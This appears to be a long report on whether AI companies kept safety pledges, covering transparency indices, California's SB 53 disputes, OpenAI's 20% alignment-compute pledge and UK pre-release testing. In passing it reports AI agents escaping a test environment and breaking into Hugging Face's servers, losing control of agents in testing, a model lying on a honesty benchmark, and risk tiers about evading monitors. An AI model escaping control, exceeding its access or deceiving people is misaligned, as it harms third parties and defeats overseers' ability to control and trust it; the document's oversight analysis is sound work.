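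There is still evidence of a real decline. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, although both wrote their own reports in both years. Stricter criteria may account for part of this, but Amazon and Google also wrote their own reports under the new criteria and lost only two and six points. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Half as many companies agreed to write a report in 2025, even though the researchers approached 23, up from 19. Several companies probably became less open, but the fall in the average is a poor measure of how much.

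One criterion, which is close to the complaint about late system cards, is whether a company evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed them "concurrent with release", so a late report shouldn't count. But the index, too, covers just one model per company. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center behind it, lists o3 as OpenAI's model, and o3 came out with a system card, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 didn't affect the score. For xAI, the index covers Grok 3, which never got a card.

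Scores also depend heavily on what researchers count. In the same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI about 80%. The study used language models to search for public documents and vote on how complete they were, and safety topics made up 45% of the total. It also reviewed the newer Grok 4.1, which did have a card, so xAI's documentation had improved. That improvement alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 14 and 80.

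### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment than on a checklist. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organized it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades.

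On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic got 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). The institute printed OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

A panel can consider conduct that a checklist of published documents would miss. The reviewers took account of lawsuits and press reports, and they criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. But readers can't trace a grade to particular evidence, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Some indicators also have nothing to do with promises, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

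This index is the best of the studies for following companies over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators came from the previous edition. Between the two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The editions still aren't fully comparable, because the new one added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

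### Agents and Chinese models

Developers publish even less about AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had their own system card, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex.

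Most of these gaps aren't lapses. Many of the agents come from companies such as HubSpot, which made none of the commitments and builds its product on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues excluded documents about the underlying model because an agent's tools, memory and planning can create dangers that tests of the model alone don't reveal. That is a good reason to want separate reports on agents. But the White House promise was to report on new models, so a developer that has reported on its model can argue that it doesn't have to report on an agent built on it.

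The lowest figures are for China. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies could have tested them privately.

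Unlike the studies of flagships, this count covers hundreds of releases and records whether the results were on time. But it starts two years before any of the commitments were made, and only two of the nine companies, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments. So most of the omissions broke no promise made to the White House or at Seoul. The 3.6% is also hard to compare with the American companies' scores, because counting every model that OpenAI or Google has released, including minor variants, would probably make them look worse than a study of one flagship each.

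### Disclosure, safety and repetition

All of these studies depend mainly on what companies publish, so a developer that publishes the results of weak tests can score better on a checklist than one that tests carefully but keeps the results private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Wang and colleagues' 53% is therefore not a measure of the share of promises kept, nor is the 3.6% a measure of the share of Chinese models that anyone tested.

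The studies are also poorly suited to finding lapses that recur, because few of them measure the same thing twice.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Basis for comparison over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, mostly through one flagship each | None; one reading at the end of 2024 |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, one flagship each | Third edition; 9 of 100 criteria unchanged |
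| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Fourth edition; 35 of 37 indicators carried over |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Second edition; criteria substantially revised |
| SemiAnalysis, as reported by China Economic Review | 857 releases by 9 companies | One count covering 2021 to 2026 |

Even the Future of Life Institute compares a company's general practices between editions without tracking a particular promise from launch to launch. Showing that a lapse recurred requires a dated record of each launch. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies report publicly on their commitments, for example six months after making them. On that schedule, the first companies to sign the White House commitments would have reported in January 2024, a year before OpenAI released Deep Research without a system card.

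## Has making safety reports a legal duty stopped the omissions?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety rules. Complaints about missing safety information have continued. By mid-September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, had accused OpenAI of violating the law over one model in February and over three releases since June. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the suit concerns a cyberattack by its models, and the laws cited on the complaint's title page predate SB 53.

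### From a published framework to a legal duty

SB 53 leaves most of the rules to the companies. A large developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publishes it on its website, and has to follow it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

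The developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. As TensorFeed summarizes the law, the report covers the model's uses and restrictions, the assessment of catastrophic risk, and the role of outside evaluators. The White House commitments had no such deadline. Between releases, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

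The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A group like the Midas Project can publish an accusation but can't collect the penalty. If each of the three later releases counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argued that such sums do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. A lawsuit might worry OpenAI more than the fine, because the state could use it to demand internal documents.

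A legal duty to follow a safety framework is only as strict as the framework the company writes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SB 53 took effect the following month, but it gave companies no obvious reason to write stricter frameworks, since they can now be fined for breaking any precise promise they make.

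Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher described the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where the state can't enforce them in the same way.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini's Deep Think

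OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the company's first to reach the "High" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that reaching this threshold required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

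OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

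That defense has two weaknesses. OpenAI clarified the rule in its own favor on the day the rule first mattered, in the document meant to show it had complied. And according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had little evidence for its belief that the model lacked it. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. SB 53 provides no independent body to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

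Google faced a similar complaint the same month. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

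A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The scores alone don't prove this, because a model can do much better on reasoning tests when it has longer to think. But Google's promise depended on how much performance had risen, whether or not the underlying model had changed. If Google did run the further tests, the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish the results during those seven days.

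Both disputes arose from general phrases. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about, as an earlier xAI case shows. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for programming. Breaches of this kind should be the easiest to identify under SB 53, but the state could not have fined xAI for this one because it happened four months before the law took effect.

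### The missing risk tiers

The February accusation against OpenAI concerned its Preparedness Framework. On May 28, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The new document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

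The tiers rank models by how dangerous their abilities are. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can finish complex, multi-step tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

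On September 14, Forlini reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category or had a corresponding section. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, where Astra reached the highest cybersecurity threshold, "critical". According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

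This last omission was more conspicuous because of its timing. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal rules, had listed "loss-of-control scenarios" among the most severe risks. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings publicly through its system cards and frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

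### Testing both positions against the framework

The reply about the Preparedness Framework doesn't settle much. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, so that is the document it has to follow. OpenAI also wrote that the two frameworks "together" describe its practices, which gives it some basis for relying on both. But it acknowledged that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so an assessment under one can't automatically replace an assessment under the other.

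The Midas Project's reading has problems too. OpenAI committed to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, calling its approach "exploratory" and saying that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI promised to give details of its assessments at launch, in system cards "or in other reporting", but never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. An omission from a system card therefore isn't conclusive if the information appeared elsewhere.

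In other, firmer passages, OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it followed this procedure for Astra, somebody at OpenAI considered the model's loss-of-control tier before the launch, and the public should have received details of the assessment.

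The public did get some of the relevant evidence. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reported tests of whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning, and the company continued to investigate a worrying trend in the results. It also found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take destructive or unauthorized actions such as getting around controls. These findings bear directly on loss of control, but they don't show which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached or why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

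The seriousness of the omission therefore varies by category. For cyberattacks, the problem is mostly labeling, because "critical" under the Preparedness Framework is close to Tier 3 in the newer document, and both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own. For manipulation, there was no tier to assign. For loss of control, readers had test results but no overall judgment, and no equivalent rating to translate. The accusation is persuasive for loss of control, although proving a violation would probably require OpenAI's internal records. The company said it documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks, so the attorney general would know which records to request.

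The three cards don't yet count as a recurrence, because the February complaint was about safeguards and the complaint about tiers came after all three releases. OpenAI's next major release was GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its card is the one to check. If it has neither the tiers nor a loss-of-control assessment, OpenAI repeated the omission after public criticism. Including both would meet the test for a fix, though the three earlier cards would still be incomplete.

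### What California's attorney general has done

In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, not the missing tiers. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, so it could be examining the missing tiers without having announced a case about them.

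Bonta sued on November 16. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

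Part of the complaint resembles an SB 53 case. The state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" and of misleading the public about its safeguards. Breaking a published framework is itself a violation of SB 53, but the state is using the older laws to argue that OpenAI's assurances deceived people and that its conduct endangered them. These laws also offer a stronger remedy than a $1 million penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

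OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out one company over a challenge every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. But the state's complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled yet, but if the state is right, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to get the information that safety reports leave out.

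Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law, and state senator Scott Wiener called the outcome a mistake. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. OpenAI could have published a complete card for every released model without reporting on those experiments.

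In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks after the request, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following the existing version.

### What the EU, New York and Illinois rules would add

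The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), so a signatory that did all the testing itself would not comply. The Code also has a guideline of 20 business days for testing. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose what part outside evaluators played, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

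The Code can also make it clear when a report is out of date. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI committed to updating its report if new evidence, such as a serious incident, materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. It also promised to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models needed updating. If it finds it has not followed the Code, it must draw up a plan to fix this. OpenAI's framework includes no such promise for breaches of the California law.

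The Code has been in force since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The four months since then are a short time to judge its effect. European officials may also learn more than the public does, since OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it maintains for the Code.

New York's RAISE Act adds less on this point. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, according to Gallagher. If a developer used the same framework in both states, omitting an assessment without violating California's law probably wouldn't violate New York's either. The main benefit is that a second set of officials could pursue an omission that California's officials had noticed and let pass.

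Illinois's SB 315 would reveal more about what happened inside a company. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. An auditor could ask OpenAI whether it had assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier and inspect the evidence for the decision. Under SB 53, outsiders can see that the tier is missing from the card but can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or kept it private.

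However, a yearly audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about three months, so an auditor might discover a problem only after the company had replaced the model. An audit is also only as strict as the framework it checks. Gallagher argued that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to follow. The alternative is for someone other than the companies to write minimum standards. Dean Ball criticizes that approach, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to write good standards, and he considers SB 53's flexibility a strength.

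None of these laws stops a developer from weakening its framework. OpenAI could make the tiers optional for every model and then comply with the new version. It promised to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days, so the public would at least find out.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. OpenAI's June proposal would instead write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That would extend Illinois's audit requirement to developers nationwide, including OpenAI.

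## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment?

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had to research on aligning superintelligence, which means making AI systems much smarter than people act as people intend. This promise is much harder to check than one to publish system cards. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up for this research, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything near the promised amount. OpenAI says it is keeping the commitment, but it doesn't seem to have published any figures that would show this.

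### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to alignment. "To date" limits the amount to a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise did not grow as the company acquired more chips. "Secured" is less clear, because OpenAI gets computing power through deals with Microsoft and could have been counting capacity it had contracted for but not yet received.

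In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to do that research on a much larger scale, which would require vast amounts of compute.

Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs, so researchers deciding whether to join could reasonably have taken the pledge as part of the offer.

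### Refused requests and the end of the team

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. Leike then wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

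In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on May 21, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team all said it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's budget was far below the pledge. Researchers could ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

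OpenAI refused the team's requests for more computing power, so the shortfall wasn't just a matter of 25 people having no use for a fifth of the company's chips. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because former staff who criticized OpenAI risked losing their shares under its exit agreements. Leike's public statement supports their claim of a shortage but not their figure for its size, since he gave no percentage. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and strong security. They also favored testing models in development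 over theoretical work on making more powerful future models safe.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman and the board soon had to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. A sixth source said the problems had been there from the start. If so, the fight over Altman can't explain why the compute never arrived.

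A more precise figure came out in 2026. A New Yorker investigation found that the team got only about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew. This fits Kahn's account, but Tech Brew's summary doesn't specify whether the figure is a share of OpenAI's July 2023 compute or of its growing total. If it is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was probably smaller still, because older chips are less powerful.

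### Three readings of the same 20%

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A company owns 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, and the amount it owns triples each year. A unit is a fixed amount of computing power, available for the whole year. The pledge could mean 5 units a year, for a total of 20 over the four years, or it could mean reserving the same 20 units for alignment every year. It could also mean 20% of whatever the company owns at the time, which is how many people summarize OpenAI's promise. The table shows the units due under each reading, with the percentage of the company's compute in brackets, and compares them with an actual allocation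 of 1–2% of its compute.

| Year | Units owned | 5 units a year | 20 units every year | 20% of whatever it owns | Actual allocation of 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 1–2 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) | 3–6 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) | 9–18 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) | 27–54 |
| Total | | 20 | 80 | 800 | 40–80 |

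The promise can be read as 20 units of compute spread over four years, 20 units every year, or 20% of whatever compute the company owns. Depending on the reading, the promised share is between 0.2% and 20% of the company's compute by the fourth year. An allocation of 1–2% breaks the promise on all three readings in the first year. In the second year it provides roughly the 5 units due under the least demanding reading, and over four years it provides at least twice the required total of 20. It falls short of 20 units in each of the first three years, though a steady 2% would reach the four-year total of 80 units. It never comes close to 20% of whatever the company owns.

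If the 1–2% refers to the original 100 units rather than the growing stock, the company delivers at most 8 units in four years, which breaks the promise under every interpretation.

OpenAI's team lasted ten months, so only the first row is much help in judging how OpenAI treated it. In that row, an allocation of 1–2% is too low unless OpenAI was allowed to leave most of the compute until the end. In the example, the company could give the team 1 or 2 units a year for three years and owe between 14 and 17 in the fourth, which would by then be at most about 0.6% of its stock. It could therefore refuse nearly every request for three years and still keep its promise.

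The most natural reading of "dedicating" is probably that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its July 2023 compute and keep it for this work throughout the four years. Reading the promise as a fifth of a growing stock contradicts the words "to date". Leaving some of the compute until later would have been sensible, since the team expected to need far more once it had an automated researcher to run. But OpenAI wanted the problem solved within four years, and compute that arrived mostly in the last year would have been of little use for the earlier experiments. OpenAI also disbanded the team in the first year, so that team could never receive the rest.

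### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman a letter asking whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. They left out the words "secured to date" from OpenAI's promise, so they asked about a larger commitment than OpenAI had made.

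Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work throughout the company, not for any single team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. He did not say how much compute the company had delivered. Altman took the same position on August 1, in a post quoted by NDTV, referring to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". His wording did not include "secured to date" and, taken literally, could commit OpenAI to a share of a much larger total.

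OpenAI (2024) had already written something similar in a safety update published in May, on the day of Kahn's article. It described safety as everything from aligning today's models to aligning far more capable ones, and added that "This work has always happened across OpenAI".

Critics object that OpenAI had tied the compute to the Superalignment team. The summary introducing the 2023 announcement gives them some support. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and most people seem to have understood the compute to be for that team. But in the body of the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike was also careful about this within weeks of the launch. When Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked him to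 describe the new team, he answered that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". So OpenAI has a fair case that the team never had an exclusive claim to all of it.

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence. The company described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. The later version of the pledge, for "safety efforts" in general, counts all of this work. A company that already spent heavily on making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests could meet such a pledge without spending anything more on aligning superintelligence.

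The broader version also doesn't explain the refused requests. If other teams were using the promised compute to align superintelligence, OpenAI could have turned down the Superalignment team and still kept its promise, but the company has never identified such teams or said how much compute they received. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had not changed the commitment, so the company does not claim to have withdrawn its promise and explained why. In practice, the new wording lets OpenAI count much more work toward the same 20%.

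### No accounting and no replacement

OpenAI has written a great deal about safety in 2026, but it appears never to have published an accounting of the 20% or a new pledge to replace it.

A 20% figure that OpenAI published recently does not account for the compute it promised to alignment. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring requires extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to updating it during training. If OpenAI uses 100 units of compute to run a model, monitoring it takes about 20 more. Even if OpenAI did nothing except run monitored models, monitoring would use only a sixth of the total, or 20 units out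 of 120. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), the company didn't say what share of its compute it was monitoring, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its total compute goes to monitoring.

This is still spending on safety, and under Kwon's reading it would count toward the pledge. It is less clear whether it would count under the 2023 wording. The Superalignment team did intend to study how people can oversee systems smarter than themselves. But much of the monitoring is meant to stop today's models from breaking out of test environments, and OpenAI would need it to continue training safely even if it had made no pledge.

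OpenAI wrote in the August post that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no amount. Three weeks later, its current chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company invests "heavily" in several approaches to alignment. Pachocki added that one of its main goals is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem, which closely resembles the Superalignment team's plan. Pachocki gave no amount either, and didn't mention the 2023 pledge or reserve any share of compute for the work. The headings in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a longer statement from November, cover containment, monitoring, misuse and the handling of incidents, but not compute for alignment.

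OpenAI's critics had hoped to learn more about the company's internal decisions from Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about the end of its safety teams. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving its AGI Readiness team and would also disband the Superalignment team. But journalists had already reported the end of the Superalignment team in May 2024. Their date is more reliable because they wrote as it happened and OpenAI confirmed that it was redistributing the team's work. Campbell may have meant what remained of the team under another name.

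Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products took computing power. Coverage of the trial doesn't seem to have included a figure for the 20%, though journalists don't report every exhibit. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The lawsuit was largely about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether it kept its promise on computing power.

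### Why outsiders can't check the promise

OpenAI has not published the two numbers an outsider would need to check the pledge: how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and how much of that compute, or its equivalent, has since gone to aligning superintelligence. Even the cost of a single project is hard to estimate from outside. When Fortune (2026) asked experts how much compute OpenAI had used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million.

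Outsiders would also need to know what OpenAI counts as alignment research, because people can reasonably disagree about what qualifies. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. That technique was key to training early AI assistants. The compute for such a project could be counted as alignment research, product development, or some of each. A generous definition of alignment could therefore raise its reported share considerably without any change in how OpenAI uses its compute.

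OpenAI could much more easily establish how much computing power Superalignment received. It set compute budgets for each team every quarter in 2023 and 2024, so it should have the records. It also measures how its staff use computing resources today and can compare one group with another. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than that of its other teams.

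OpenAI could reasonably keep the absolute numbers secret, since competitors could use them to estimate how large a model it might be able to train. A percentage would reveal much less. An auditor could examine the records in private and confirm that, say, 12% of the compute secured by July 2023 had gone to alignment research, with a public list of the kinds of work that counted. The senators asked for little more than this in 2024.

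No one outside OpenAI is currently responsible for checking whether it kept this promise. SB 53 requires the company to follow its safety framework, but OpenAI made the pledge in an announcement. OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November 2026, but *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, not how it divides its chips among teams.

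OpenAI has quite possibly met the pledge in its narrowest form by now. Its compute has grown enormously since 2023. If it had grown as fast as the invented company's, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of what OpenAI has today, and a company that spends heavily on alignment could meet the pledge without trying to. OpenAI could also point out that the pledge's four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

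Neither argument changes the outcome for the Superalignment team, which asked for chips in 2023 and 2024 and no longer exists. OpenAI's failure is unremedied if the pledge was to support that team's research when it needed the compute. If the pledge covered the whole company, OpenAI may or may not have kept it, and outsiders won't be able to tell in July 2027 either unless OpenAI publishes its figures.

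## Did developers let the UK institute test models before release between 2023 and 2025?

Some developers did, for some models. By April 2024 only Google DeepMind had reportedly given the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a model before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI did so later that year. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025. Google disclosed this five months later, when 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety commitments. It then gave the institute early access to its next flagship model, Gemini 3. Outsiders can't calculate how often developers complied, because the British government refuses to say which models the institute has received.

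### Was there a promise to break?

The Bletchley statement of November 2023 did not commit any company to hand over a model. But six days after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had helped organize it as the prime minister's representative, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing for the most extreme risks "before they release the next generation of their models", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

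Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments. Companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for some national security risks, and they face pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but he expected strong commercial pressure to release GPT-4's successor early.

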